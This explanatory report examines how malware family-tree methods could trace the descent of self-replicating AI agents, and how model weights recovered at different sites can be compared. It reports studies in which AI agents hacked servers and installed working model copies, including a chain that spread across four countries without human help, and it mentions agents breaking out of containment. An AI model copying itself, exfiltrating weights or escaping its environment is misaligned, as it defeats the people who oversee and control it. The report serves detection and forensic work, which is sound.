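# Malware lineage analysis applied to tracking change in AI agent populations

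## AI agent populations and the tracking problem

Malware lineage analysis reconstructs the family trees of malicious programs. Security researchers compare the code of programs caught at different times and use the parts they share to infer which version came from which. In principle, investigators could also work out how AI agents are related by comparing the agents' behavior and the models, instructions and software recovered from different machines. Most of the individual techniques have some track record in research on malware or language models. In published work, nobody has applied the whole method to a self-sustaining population of AI agents, not least because nobody has confirmed finding one.

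### The parts of an agent

An AI agent is a language model together with the prompt, software and tools that let it act over many steps. The model on its own only turns text into more text. The surrounding software gives it a task, runs the commands it writes, feeds back the results and repeats the process.

The model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how it responds. For a capable model they fill tens or hundreds of gigabytes. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download ("open-weight" models). Others keep them on their own servers and sell access through an API, a connection over which a customer's software sends text and receives the reply. The system prompt contains the standing instructions the model receives before it starts work. The scaffold, which many papers call the harness, is the software that runs the model's loop, tools and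 memory. Memory is whatever the agent has stored for later use, usually notes and logs in ordinary files. The agent also uses accounts, passwords and the servers it runs on, but these are not part of it.

A copy inherits only some of this. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) treats copying as the transfer of weights, harness and prompt. Memory carries over only if the memory files are copied too, so a new copy may start with its parent's notes or with none. Copies can share an account, since a password works from any machine. Each copy runs on a new server, often with different hardware and settings.

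When an agent built on a proprietary model copies itself, the weights stay with the developer. The copy gets the scaffold, the prompt and a key to the developer's API. If the developer replaces the model behind that API, every copy changes on the same day, even though no file on their machines has changed.

### Two sightings, several possible histories

An agent population is a set of running agents linked by copying, shared parts or a common operator. A sighting is one dated observation of an agent, with whatever files or traces the investigators recovered.

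Suppose that in March an investigator finds an agent on a rented server. It has a scaffold of a few thousand lines, with a misspelt variable name that appears in no public code, and it runs a mid-sized open-weight model. In June someone finds another agent on a server in a different country. Its scaffold, including the misspelling, is the same except for about fifty lines, and its prompt is nearly identical, but its model comes from a different developer. The June agent also completes tasks that the March agent failed.

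The lineage of these agents is the actual history of which version descended from which. Whoever launched them may have a record of it, but the investigators do not. They can instead infer a phylogeny, a tree or network of relatedness, from similarities and differences between the agents. A tree built from the scaffolds shows the March and June agents as close relatives, while one built from the weights shows them as unrelated because their models share no ancestor. Both trees are correct, since the June agent got its software from one place and its model from another. Neither tree shows the direction of descent. The sighting dates suggest that the March version came first, but they only show when somebody looked, and the June version could be an older branch that nobody had noticed.

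The harder question is how the June agent became more capable. The agents may have changed themselves through self-modification, a heritable change that an agent makes to its own weights, prompt, memory or scaffold. A person may have edited the old version and launched it again, which is a re-release. Or an outside developer may have published a better model that somebody then swapped in, which is an upstream release.

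These explanations can overlap. In the example, the new model is an upstream release no matter who installed it. If the March agent downloaded the model and pointed its own scaffold at it, the change was also self-modification, even though the improvement was made elsewhere. Explaining the change therefore requires finding out both where the added capability was made and who put it into the agent. A recovered weights file may show where the capability was made but not who installed it.

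How a population improves affects what an observer should expect next. A population that improves because a person keeps re-releasing it depends on that person, who may be arrested or lose interest. One that improves by adopting published models does so in steps, on public dates, and defenders can test the next model before the agents have it. If the agents improve themselves without an operator, there is nobody to find and no release to wait for, and each change might make the next one easier.

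That last possibility is close to what *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues) calls "autonomous replication and adaptation", the ability to acquire resources, create copies and adapt to novel challenges. A rising count of sightings is some evidence of copying but very little evidence of adaptation, because the count would rise in the same way if every copy were identical.

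### What controlled tests of replication have found

For some years researchers tested the parts of replication separately. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built a test suite called RepliBench from component tasks such as setting up persistent control of a network of machines. The institute treats failure on those tasks as evidence that a model probably cannot replicate, but does not claim that a model that passes them all can replicate from end to end. Other researchers tested the whole copying step, but gave the model access to the target in advance. Air and colleagues cite one such test, in which an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family copied itself in 70% of attempts.

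In a May 2026 paper, Air and colleagues, who work with the Berkeley AI safety group Palisade Research, combined hacking and model copying in one test. The agent ran on one machine, and a second machine ran a web application with a single planted weakness. One prompt told the agent to break into the second machine and install a full copy of a model and its harness there. A run counted as a success once the copy answered requests.

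The result that made headlines was a rise from 6% to 81% in about a year, between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). OpenAI's models went from 0 of 47 runs with GPT-5 to 12 of 36 with GPT-5.4. These rates leave out runs in which the model refused the task. Counting refusals, the figure for Opus 4.6 falls to 72%. The paper also records how far each run got, and for the Claude models those counts locate the improvement:

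| Model | Runs without refusal | Gained full control of target | Got the weights onto target | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 |

The oldest model broke into the target every time. Newer models improved almost entirely at the steps that follow, moving a very large file and getting a model server to run on an unfamiliar machine.

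The 81% is the rate at which one model installed a different model. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so in these runs they installed the weights of an open model, Qwen3.5-122B. A phylogeny built from weights would therefore not connect the installed model to its installer. Only the open-weight models copied themselves in the strict sense, and they did so at lower rates. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 runs and the larger Qwen3.5-122B in 9 of 47, not counting another 77 times it refused.

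The copies could also replicate themselves. In one demonstration, the researchers gave a single prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. It installed a copy of itself on a machine in the United States, that copy installed another in Finland, and the Finnish copy installed one in India. This all happened within 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human intervention, and the researchers then stopped the chain. In the laboratory version, which was repeated more times, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third.

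The replicas in these experiments ended up with different folder layouts, startup scripts and configuration formats. The team varied some of these settings on purpose between experiments, but it also let the agents decide how to set up each copy, so small differences between two sightings need not mean that someone developed the agent further. In a minority of successful runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, the public model repository, without being told to, instead of copying them from the machine it was running on. Identical weights at two sites are therefore weak evidence that one site copied from the other, since both may have downloaded the same public file. Air and colleagues report that replicas mostly kept the original's abilities, but the experiments did not test whether later generations improved.

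It is unclear how far the results carry over to real networks. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted by Futurism, called the test environments "soft jelly" and doubted that the agents would do as well in a company with even moderate monitoring. The paper concedes most of this. Its targets had no defensive layers, and the prompt named the machine to attack. Outside the laboratory, the paper says, the main obstacle is probably finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable graphics processors. Palisade also published a simulator in which Opus produces 13,000 replicas in twelve hours, but it assumes an endless supply of targets, and The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the researchers call the number an upper limit.

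O'Reilly's other objection was size. The Qwen3.5-122B files total about 119 gigabytes, and he thought sending that much data through a company's network for every new host would reveal the agent. That seems right for an ordinary office network but less convincing for the machines that could run such a model, because servers with large graphics processors download models all the time. The smaller Qwen models also made working copies, from smaller files.

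### Anthropic's tests on small models

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published work on how little hardware a replicating agent could run on. According to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), models with 30 billion parameters (individual weights) or fewer could already do many of the separate tasks replication requires, but could not reliably complete the whole sequence. Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices* reports that in one test a model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

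Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), a partisan piece that quotes Anthropic's post at length, gives more detailed figures. The researchers linked 15 Android television boxes, at about $55 each, and ran Google's Gemma model across them at 0.39 tokens per second. A token is a word or a piece of one, so the cluster would produce about 34,000 tokens a day, which is very slow for an agent that has to read error messages and try again. In the replication test, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, spread to all eight test machines in four of five trials. Anthropic had left network ports unlocked and called the outcome an "upper bound on real-world success".

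GLM-5.2 is far too large for a television box, though. It ran on a separate server and installed a small Llama model on each target. As with Palisade's Claude runs, what arrived on the new machine was not the model that had put it there, and calling this self-replication stretches the word. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* adds that no other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence. (Anthropic also said that models stronger than GLM-5.2 could do it, presumably proprietary ones.)

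Anthropic projected from these results that, if small models keep improving at their historical rate, one small enough to run on cheap devices could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026. This projection is the weakest part of the argument because it assumes that a model will soon be both small enough for such devices and able to complete the whole sequence, which no tested model was.

Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the post an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" (Geo News, 2026). The suspicion is fair because Anthropic competes with the developers of the open-weight models it tested, but it does not undermine the measurements. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought the scenario was reasonable to consider but that its likelihood was unknown. In *What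 Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) judged the threat less novel than it seems.

Unlocked ports made the test easy, but conventional malware had already taken over enormous numbers of similar devices, which supports Anthropic's case on this point. Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked machines under one controller), included more than 1.8 million Android devices, according to Cybernews. Completing the remaining steps unaided, at a fraction of a token per second, is probably a bigger obstacle to a small model establishing a self-sustaining population than gaining access to devices.

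### Whether such a population exists

No confirmed case of a fully autonomous "rogue replicator" was publicly known at the start of December 2026. Anthropic said in October that none existed, Financial Express reported. That same month, Sourbut (2026) wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI agents had already broken into outside systems and broken out of the environments meant to hold them, but he still classed full escape as hypothetical.

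The agent incidents of 2026 fit that description. According to Virtualization Review (2026), Anthropic said none of its models had tried to copy or exfiltrate itself during the breaches it disclosed in July. At the end of November, *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) sorted the year's headlines about escaped AI into a containment failure, misconfigured evaluations, a flaw in how a coding tool trusted its host machine, and a controlled study. None of these is a self-sustaining population.

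The closest example is another laboratory result. In *Import AI 467*, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a prototype virus built by researchers at the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere. The virus runs open-weight models on the graphics processors of the machines it infects and uses them to work out how to infect more. Clark introduces it with the words "self-sustaining and self-replicating AI viruses are here", which is true of the prototype, but such viruses are not spreading on the open internet.

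A lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence of absence than it sounds. A population running on television boxes and doubling every few days might go unnoticed for some time, and the people who found it would probably see odd traffic from a few devices before they recognized a population. They would start with only a few recovered files and the dates those files were found, whereas Palisade's team knew the lineage of every copy because they had started the chain and kept the logs.

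## How malware family trees are built from code

Malware analysts, too, usually start with little more than recovered files and dates. They collect samples of one family, undo any obfuscation, and break the code into small pieces. Then they measure how many pieces each pair of samples shares, group the samples into versions, connect the versions, and work out which came first. Researchers have run this procedure on real malware, but only some could check the result against a known history.

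### Collecting and unpacking the samples

Several of the studies rely on VirusTotal, a service that runs uploaded files through dozens of antivirus products. The products often disagree about which family a file belongs to, so researchers reconcile the names with software such as AVClass. *The Tangled Genealogy of IoT Malware* (Cozzi, Vervier and colleagues, 2020) compared 93,652 samples of malware for routers, cameras and other connected devices. AVClass could not assign a family name to 3,717 of them. The team also found at least 62 samples that they believed were misnamed, by looking for samples that sat among another family in the finished trees. The wrong names all seemed to come from heavy code sharing between families.

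Packing makes malware harder to compare. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a short routine that restores the original in memory when the program runs. Malware authors pack the same program repeatedly, each time producing a file that looks new to antivirus software. Comparing the packed files directly therefore means comparing packers instead of the original programs. Karim, Walenstein and colleagues (2005) demonstrated this in *Malware Phylogeny Generation using Permutations of Code* by packing two worms (programs that spread on their own), Bagle and Skudex, with two common tools. Many of the packed files grouped by packer rather than by worm.

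Haq, Chica and colleagues (2017), in *Malware Lineage in the Wild*, got around packing by letting the malware unpack itself. They recorded each sample running in a virtual machine, replayed the recording, and watched for memory that the program first wrote to and then executed, a sign of unpacking. Each time this happened, they saved the memory that had changed. A disassembler, which translates bytes back into instructions, then had to find where each function (a self-contained block of code) began.

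To see how much this recovered, they packed 21 ordinary programs with 18 different packers. On average they got back 69% of the original functions, and 27% of what they recovered was noise, mostly the packers' own code. The losses did not make related samples look different, because the disassembler missed the same functions whichever packer they used. When they packed every release of PuTTY, a remote-login program, with a randomly chosen packer, they got exactly the same graph as from the unpacked releases. Their method does not handle packers that rewrite the original code to run on their own virtual machine.

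Packing was a smaller problem for Cozzi and colleagues, because malware for connected devices is rarely packed. Only 6,752 of their samples were packed, all with variants of one well-known tool. But about 94% of the files contained a copy of the standard C library, which would make unrelated programs look closely related. The team had to find the boundary between the malware author's code and the library code in each file, then discard the library code. Investigators comparing agents would similarly have to exclude any public framework that two scaffolds share.

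Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *MASCOT*, worked from source code, which avoided both packing and disassembly. They collected 6,032 Windows malware projects from GitHub, dated 2000 to 2025, and reviewed them by hand. However, most malware authors never publish their source, so the collection may not resemble the malware that people catch.

### Breaking code into comparable pieces

The simplest piece is an n-gram, a run of n consecutive items. In an example from *Towards Automatic Software Lineage Inference* (Jang, Woo and Brumley, 2013), a four-byte window slides along a program, so the five bytes 8b 5d d4 85 db yield two 4-grams, 8b5dd485 and 5dd485db. Byte n-grams are quick to extract because they need no disassembly. They are also fragile, because inserting a few lines of code can shift addresses elsewhere in the program and change every n-gram that contains a shifted address.

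Karim and colleagues used instructions instead of bytes, keeping only the name of each operation and dropping the numbers it works on. Some malware shuffles its own code each time it copies itself, and malware writers may rearrange code to get past antivirus signatures. To handle this, Karim and colleagues used the n-perm, an n-gram in which order does not matter. The string abcab contains three different 3-grams (abc, bca and cab) but only one 3-perm, which occurs three times.

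They illustrate the difference with two short programs, where each letter stands for one instruction:

- ABCDefghIJKL
- JIKLefghACBD

Somebody has swapped the first and last blocks and exchanged two neighboring instructions inside each of those two blocks. With 4-grams, the only match is efgh, which covers 4 of the 12 instructions. With 4-perms, all three blocks match, covering all 12. The looser matching of 4-perms also finds more accidental matches between unrelated programs, and a larger n reduces these.

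To test the idea, Karim and colleagues rearranged three Bagle worms by hand without changing what they did. Within a larger collection, they compared each worm with its rearranged copy, along with three pairs of unrelated malware. A good measure should give the rearranged pairs high scores and the unrelated pairs low ones. The gap between the average scores peaked at 0.85 for n-grams (n = 5) and 0.91 for n-perms (n = 10). N-perms did slightly better, but the result depends on three worms that the researchers had rearranged themselves.

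Larger pieces of code come from the control-flow graph, a map of the paths a program can take as it runs. Its nodes are basic blocks, which are sequences of instructions that always execute together, and its links are the jumps between them. Jang and colleagues treated each basic block as one feature, after removing details that can vary without changing the code's purpose. An instruction that adds the number 0x2c to a particular register becomes "add a number to a register", and every conditional jump becomes a generic jump. They report that treating the jumps alike notably improved their results.

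Haq and colleagues reduced each function to a single number, a hash, that stays the same as long as the relevant content does. Their preferred hash assigns a small prime number to each type of instruction and multiplies the primes together. If "push" is 2, "move" is 3 and "call" is 5, then a function with two pushes, a move and a call has the hash 2 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 60, whatever order the instructions come in. They left out padding instructions that do nothing. Hashes are easy to index, so an analyst can look up every sample that contains a given function without comparing the samples in pairs.

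Source code allows better comparisons. Li and colleagues used a tool called Deckard, which parses each function into a tree of grammatical parts and counts the parts of each type, so renaming variables makes no difference. They also found that bugs are copied along with code. Of the 20 programs that reused the most code from the Mydoom worm, 13 had a particular type of coding flaw that appeared in only 7% of the C and C++ programs in the collection. A shared mistake is useful evidence because nobody copies one on purpose, but a common type of flaw is weaker evidence than a specific mistake like the misspelt variable name in the March and June agents.

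*MalTree* (Amalan, Smaragdakis and Viering, 2026) uses neural networks to compare malware samples, rather than relying on pieces chosen by hand. For each sample, the researchers collected the contents of its memory while it ran, a log of what it did in a test environment, and an image made by turning its bytes into colored pixels. The networks condensed this data into a list of 1,000 numbers called an embedding, and the researchers used the distance between two embeddings as a measure of the difference between the samples. This method can combine very different types of evidence, but the distance does not show which functions two samples have in common. The researchers also trained the final network to recognize known families, so the tree's grouping of samples into families partly reflects that training.

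At first, Cozzi and colleagues also grouped malware using a broad mixture of 146 features, covering file properties, text strings, network traffic and behavior in a test environment. They kept adjusting the mixture, but the groups were still noisy, so they switched to comparing functions.

### Measuring similarity

The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, which is the number of pieces two samples share divided by the number of distinct pieces in the two combined. Suppose sample A has 100 function hashes, sample B has 110, and they share 84. Together they contain 100 + 110 − 84 = 126 distinct hashes, so their similarity is 84/126, or about 0.67.

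Other measures use the same counts. The symmetric distance is the number of pieces found in only one sample, here 16 + 26 = 42. Containment divides the number of shared pieces by the size of the smaller sample, which gives 84/100 = 0.84. Containment is more informative when a large program contains a small one, because the large program's extra code lowers the Jaccard figure.

Amalan and colleagues found that similarity scores can miss shared code. They compared botnet families related to Mirai, whose leaked source code gave rise to many variants, using the lists of functions that each program imports or exports. Mirai had a Jaccard similarity of 0.82 with a variant called Okiru but only 0.04 with MooBot, which on its own would suggest that Mirai and MooBot are unrelated. Yet MooBot contains 14 of the 37 attack, scanning and process-killing functions that Mirai exports, under the same names.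 Its developers had built it with a different version of the standard C library, and the library's functions dominated the score. A high score is fairly good evidence of some connection once library code is removed, but a low score can result from comparing the wrong parts of the code.

Comparing every pair also takes much more computation as the number of samples grows. Cozzi and colleagues had 36,574 samples for one type of processor, which makes about 669 million pairs. They used a search method that compares each new sample only with the neighbors of samples it already resembles, which reduced the work to an average of 244 comparisons per sample. This method can miss some links, and it would be unnecessary for a few dozen recovered agents.

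### Separating disguised copies from versions

If every file gets its own place in the tree, a malware author who packs one program a thousand times will appear to have released a thousand versions. Haq and colleagues wrote that all earlier lineage methods had this problem. They proposed treating two samples as the same version only if they contain exactly the same set of function hashes, so adding, removing or altering a function makes a new version. To check this quickly, they sorted each sample's function hashes, joined them and hashed the result, so that disguised copies of one version get the same final hash.

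A similarity threshold can't reliably tell versions apart, because a real update may change only one line. The team tried BinDiff, a widely used comparison tool, and counted two programs as the same version when all their functions matched with scores above 0.9. This merged different versions in 7 of 13 open-source programs, while the prime-product hash found the right number of versions in all 13. One of the programs, Fzputtygen, comes with the file-transfer software FileZilla. It had 108 releases in the test but only 19 distinct versions of its compiled code, since most releases changed something elsewhere in the package. The prime-product hash found all 19 versions, while a hash of the exact bytes counted 30.

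The team grouped 7,793 malware samples from ten families into versions, with an average of one version for every 26 samples. The 1,354 samples in the Sytro family formed six versions. The 131 Picsys samples formed three successive versions. The first had 5 samples with 16 functions. The second had 95 samples with those 16 functions and 351 more. The third had 31 samples with 379 functions, including all 367 from the second.

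These malware figures depend heavily on the choice of hash. For the Allaple family, the prime-product hash gave 6 versions and the exact-byte hash gave 311, of which 278 contained a single sample. The two hashes agreed completely for only one of the ten families. Six is more believable than 311 because the prime-product hash did well on the open-source programs, but nobody had Allaple's real history to check it against.

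The rule can also split one version in two, because compiling the same source code with a different compiler or different settings changes many functions. Haq and colleagues thought this would be rare in real malware because packing already disguises the code. That may be true of Windows malware, but authors who target connected devices compile the same code for many kinds of processor. When Cozzi and colleagues drew the tree for one of these families, Gafgyt, on ARM processors, it had two roughly mirrored halves that differed by a compiler setting.

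Function hashes cover code but not data such as stored text, so an update that changed only the address of a control server would not count as a new version. This gap is usually minor for malware, but an agent's prompt and weights are also data, and they determine most of what it does. Investigators would have to decide which differences count for each part of an agent. If any difference in any file counted, the copies in the replication tests by Air and colleagues would be separate versions merely because their startup scripts differed.

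### Trees, straight lines and graphs

Once analysts have the versions and the distances between them, they choose a type of diagram. An undirected tree links versions by similarity but doesn't show which version descended from which. If A is linked to B and B to C, the history could have run from A through B to C or from C through B to A, or B could be the ancestor of both. A straight line puts the versions in a single order, which suits a program that one author keeps updating. A directed graph has arrows from parent to child, and a version can have several children (a branch) or several parents (a merge).

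Cozzi and colleagues drew an undirected minimum spanning tree for each of the six main types of processor. A minimum spanning tree connects all the samples with the smallest possible total distance and leaves out every other link, so it is readable even with tens of thousands of samples.

Biologists use a different type of tree, in which all the samples sit at the tips and the branching points represent unobserved ancestors. This design is more cautious because it does not treat one sample as the parent of another, when the real parent may never have been collected. Amalan and colleagues built trees of this type for 103,883 samples from 538 families. They tried two standard algorithms, UPGMA and neighbor-joining, and the choice between them matters when some programs change faster than others.

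UPGMA joins the two closest samples, treats them as one group, and repeats until everything is connected. This works if all lineages change at about the same rate. Suppose instead that A and B are close relatives, and so are C and D, but somebody has rewritten large parts of B and D. The distances might then be:

| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| **B** | | 8 | 13 |
| **C** | | | 7 |

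UPGMA joins A to C, because 3 is the smallest distance, and gets the family wrong. Neighbor-joining makes an allowance for samples that are far from everything. When r samples remain, it multiplies the distance between two of them by r − 2 and then subtracts the sum of all distances from each one. The distances from A add up to 18, those from B to 28 and those from C to 18. The pair A and B therefore gets 2 × 7 − 18 − 28 = −32, while A and C get 2 × 3 − 18 − 18 = −30. The algorithm joins the pair with the lowest score, A and B. (C and D tie with them, and joining either pair first gives the same tree.)

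Malware families seem to change at very different rates. Amalan and colleagues measured how far each family's embeddings moved per year and found that some moved more than ten times as fast as others. There is no obvious reason to expect the rates for agents to vary less, especially if some agents can change their own scaffolds and others cannot.

Neither kind of tree can represent a merge, and merges are common in malware. Capsaicin, a variant in the Tsunami family, contains code copied from Mirai that generates random internet addresses. Copying a part into a lineage that did not descend from its source is called horizontal transfer. A tree has to either leave out this transfer or put Capsaicin in the wrong place.

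Haq and colleagues handle merges by building a tree first and adding links afterwards. They start from a root and repeatedly attach whichever remaining version shares the most functions with a version already in the tree. Then they go back over each version and list the functions it did not get from its parent. If another branch contains more than three of those functions, it becomes an additional parent. For instance, if a version has 20 functions that its parent lacks and another branch contains 15 of them, the algorithm adds a link from that branch. The link is reasonable but not certain, since both versions could have taken the 15 functions from a public source that is missing from the collection.

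Their algorithm also allows for families with no single origin. When the remaining versions have less than 2% in common with anything in the tree, it starts again from the smallest of them, and if the two lines share no function at all, it leaves them unconnected. The MalTree algorithms always connect everything. They linked Mirai to Conti, a ransomware family, and to two other families for which Amalan and colleagues found no supporting evidence. These links were weaker than those to Mirai's known relatives, but the team had no principled cutoff for deciding which to believe.

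### Working out which version came first

Similarity is symmetric, so finding the direction of descent requires other information. If A and B are 0.67 similar, that figure would be the same whether A came from B, B came from A, or both came from something else.

Growth is one clue to which version came first. Programs tend to get larger and more complex as their developers add features, a pattern described by Lehman's laws of software evolution. Jang and colleagues therefore took the smallest and least complex version as the root, measuring complexity by the number of independent paths through the code. Haq and colleagues chose the version with the lowest combination of size and average distance from all the others. In 2 of their 13 open-source programs, this method picked the second-oldest version instead of the oldest.

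Jang and colleagues also tried a distance that depends on direction. It counts 2 for every deleted feature and 1 for every added one, on the theory that developers add code more readily than they remove it. In the earlier example, turning A into B means deleting 16 functions and adding 26, for a distance of 2 × 16 + 26 = 58. The distance from B to A is 2 × 26 + 16 = 68, so A looks like the ancestor. But with these weights, the gap between the two distances always equals the difference in size, here 10, so the smaller program always looks like the ancestor. The measure restates the growth assumption and does not give an analyst a second piece of evidence.

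Code tends to grow from one version to the next, but cleanups shrink it. Jang and colleagues list refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) and the undoing of earlier changes among the difficult cases for their method. The assumption that newer versions are larger is even less reliable for agents, since someone who shortens a system prompt to save money on tokens would make the newer version look like the older one.

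Dates are the other obvious source, but they can be missing or wrong. The Linux files that Cozzi and colleagues studied have no compilation date. Amalan and colleagues had creation dates but could not rely on them, since some files from families that appeared after 2010 were dated 1970, and a malware author can also plant a false date. Both teams instead used the date each sample was first submitted to VirusTotal, which may be long after the program first appeared. Haq and colleagues decided not to use collection dates.

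Analysts may also know the root from outside the data, for example because an author published the original source code. Biologists use a related method called outgroup rooting, in which they include one distant relative and place the root on the branch that leads to it. Amalan and colleagues used their oldest sample as the outgroup, which put 87.1% of closely related pairs from the neighbor-joining tree in the order of their submission dates. Placing the root halfway along the tree's longest path put 63.1% in order, compared with about 50% for guessing.

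A method that gets most pairs of families right can still produce embarrassing errors. Amalan and colleagues measured how far two families had moved from their common ancestor and treated the one that had moved less as older. By this rule Bashlite came out as a descendant of Mirai, with the strongest link of any family, and the researchers counted the result as confirmed. But they also write that Mirai's authors borrowed its scanning code from Bashlite, so the two families are related but the tree apparently has the direction of descent backwards. A likely reason is that Bashlite was among the fastest-changing families they measured, and the rule makes such families look young whatever their age.

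### Checking the trees against known histories

The six studies differ a great deal in what they could check their results against.

| Study | What the researchers tested | What they checked it against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karim and colleagues | Placement of 3 newly caught worms | Details inside the worms, antivirus names | All 3 in the right family |
| Jang and colleagues | 1,777 builds of ordinary programs, 114 malware samples | Known histories | 72% to 98%, depending on the type of history |
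| Haq and colleagues | 631 releases of 13 open-source programs | Version numbers | 95% on average |
| Cozzi and colleagues | 2,091 candidate variants | Leaked source code, some manual checks | 240 confirmed |
| Li and colleagues | Links between C and C++ programs | Case studies | No accuracy score |
| Amalan and colleagues | Order of closely related samples | First-submission dates | 87.1% in the right order |

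Karim and colleagues wanted to compare their family tree with one drawn by experts but could not get one. They checked their three new worms by examining the contents, and one contained the same 145 website addresses that the security company Symantec had listed for a known version of Bagle. This is convincing evidence of which version that worm was, but it doesn't show whether the shape of the tree is correct.

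Cozzi and colleagues confirmed 240 variants by finding matching source code online. The other 1,851 may also be real, since much of the code has never leaked. About half of all their samples matched leaked source code at least partly, but only 740 matched a whole program exactly, which suggests that people who reuse malware usually edit it. The team acknowledged that they didn't try very hard to work out which sample came first, because they thought finding the similarities and changes mattered more.

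Li and colleagues offer weaker evidence. In their main example, a malware project called Kernelhub-master, the two later projects on the line of descent kept the same name, so the link is almost certainly real, but anybody could have found it by searching for that name. They warn that Deckard produces false matches but did not measure how many. They inferred the direction of descent from GitHub dates, which show when a project began or when somebody copied it on the site, but old code can reach GitHub years after its author wrote it.

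The 87.1% for MalTree comes from a large but narrow test. The test covers only pairs that share an immediate parent in the tree, so it does not check the deeper branches that connect one family to another. It also uses submission dates twice, first to choose the root and then to judge the order. The 87.1% includes outliers, and removing them raised it only slightly, to 88.5%.

Two of the studies had real histories to compare against. Jang and colleagues built iLine to infer lineages and iEval to grade them. One of the measures they recommend counts the pairs of versions that the inferred history puts in the wrong order. If the true order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the system returns 1, 3, 4, 5, 2, then 3 of the 10 pairs are wrong, although only one version is out of place. For histories that run in a straight line, iLine's average accuracy was 95.8% on ordinary programs and 97.8% on malware. For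 histories with branches and merges, it was 84.0% on ordinary programs and 72.0% on malware.

The malware in Jang and colleagues' study had a known lineage because it came from a research program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Haq and colleagues describe this malware as synthetic. To find out how well their method could work at its best, Jang and colleagues also compiled many of the ordinary programs themselves with the same settings and used cleaner instruction listings than a disassembler would produce. An investigator working with files from a hijacked server should therefore expect worse results.

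Haq and colleagues got their 95% accuracy with the same pair-by-pair measure, on ordinary released programs and without telling the algorithm what kind of history to expect. Their own version of iLine scored 93% on the same programs when it assumed a straight-line history and 84% when it allowed for branches. The most common mistake was minor and occurred when a version looked more like the one two releases later than like its immediate successor. They had no history to check the ten malware families against and gave no accuracy figure for them.

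The average also mostly reflects programs that developed in straight lines, which made up 12 of the 13. Only the text editor Notepad++ had branches and merges, and the new algorithm scored 64% on it, below both versions of iLine (76% and 71%). One program is limited evidence, but together with the 72% that Jang and colleagues got on branching malware, it suggests that these methods are good at ordering one developer's releases and considerably worse at reconstructing mixed ancestry. An agent like the one found in June has mixed ancestry from the start, because its scaffold and model come from different places.

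## Comparing model weights recovered at different sites

Investigators have to compare two agents' models separately from their scaffolds. If they recover the weight files at both sites, the comparison is in some ways easier than with malware. The files don't need to be disassembled, and if the models have the same architecture (the same arrangement of layers), the weight at a given position has the same function in both. Researchers can usually tell whether two models share an origin, unless somebody has made an effort to hide it. They are much less reliable at telling which model came first, and a shared origin is often weak evidence about who is running the agents.

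### Identical files

The quickest check is to compare the files' hashes, which are short strings computed from all the bytes in each file. If two files have the same SHA-256 hash, investigators can treat them as identical, because the chance of two different files sharing one is negligible. But changing a single byte gives a completely different hash, so a mismatch does not show how much the files differ.

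Related models often have different hashes. People quantize models, which means storing the weights at lower precision, so that they run on cheaper hardware. In *modelDNA* (2026), Bin Adil and Aamir tested a 4-bit version of Mistral-7B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. This version takes up 4.4 gigabytes instead of about 15. People also fine-tune models, which means training them further on new data. Quantizing or fine-tuning a model changes its hash, and so does converting the same weights to another file format.

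Fine-tuning sometimes leaves the original weIghts file unchanged. LoRA, a popular method that needs relatively little compute, freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. If the operator keeps those matrices in a separate file, the main weights still match the public release exactly, and an investigator who hashes only the largest file will miss the customization.

### Measuring how far apart two models are

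To recognize an altered copy, investigators need a measure that falls gradually as the weights change. Two simple ones treat the models as long lists of numbers, a and b:

- cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)
- relative difference = |a − b| / |a|

Here a · b means multiplying the matching weights and adding up the results, and |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Suppose a model had only four weights:

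| Model | Weights | Cosine with original | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.31, −0.12, 0.18, −0.42 | 1 | 0% |
| Rounded copy | 0.3, −0.1, 0.2, −0.4 | 0.998 | 6% |
| Fine-tuned copy | 0.31, −0.12, 0.21, −0.46 | 0.999 | 9% |
| Unrelated model | 0.12, 0.31, 0.42, 0.18 | 0 | 141% |

The fine-tuned copy differs from the original by 0.03 and 0.04 in its last two weights, so the difference has a length of √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05, about 9% of the original's length of 0.565. With four weights, an unrelated model would have a cosine of 0 with the original only by luck, but with billions of weights the cosine would almost certainly be close to 0. The 4-bit Mistral-7B had a cosine of 0.998 with the original Mistral-7B and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

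The rounded and fine-tuned copies have nearly the same cosine, and this also happens with real models. Bin Adil and Aamir warn that rounding to four bits or fewer moves the weights about as far as light fine-tuning does. Their tool can still identify the parent, but it can't distinguish rounding from light fine-tuning.

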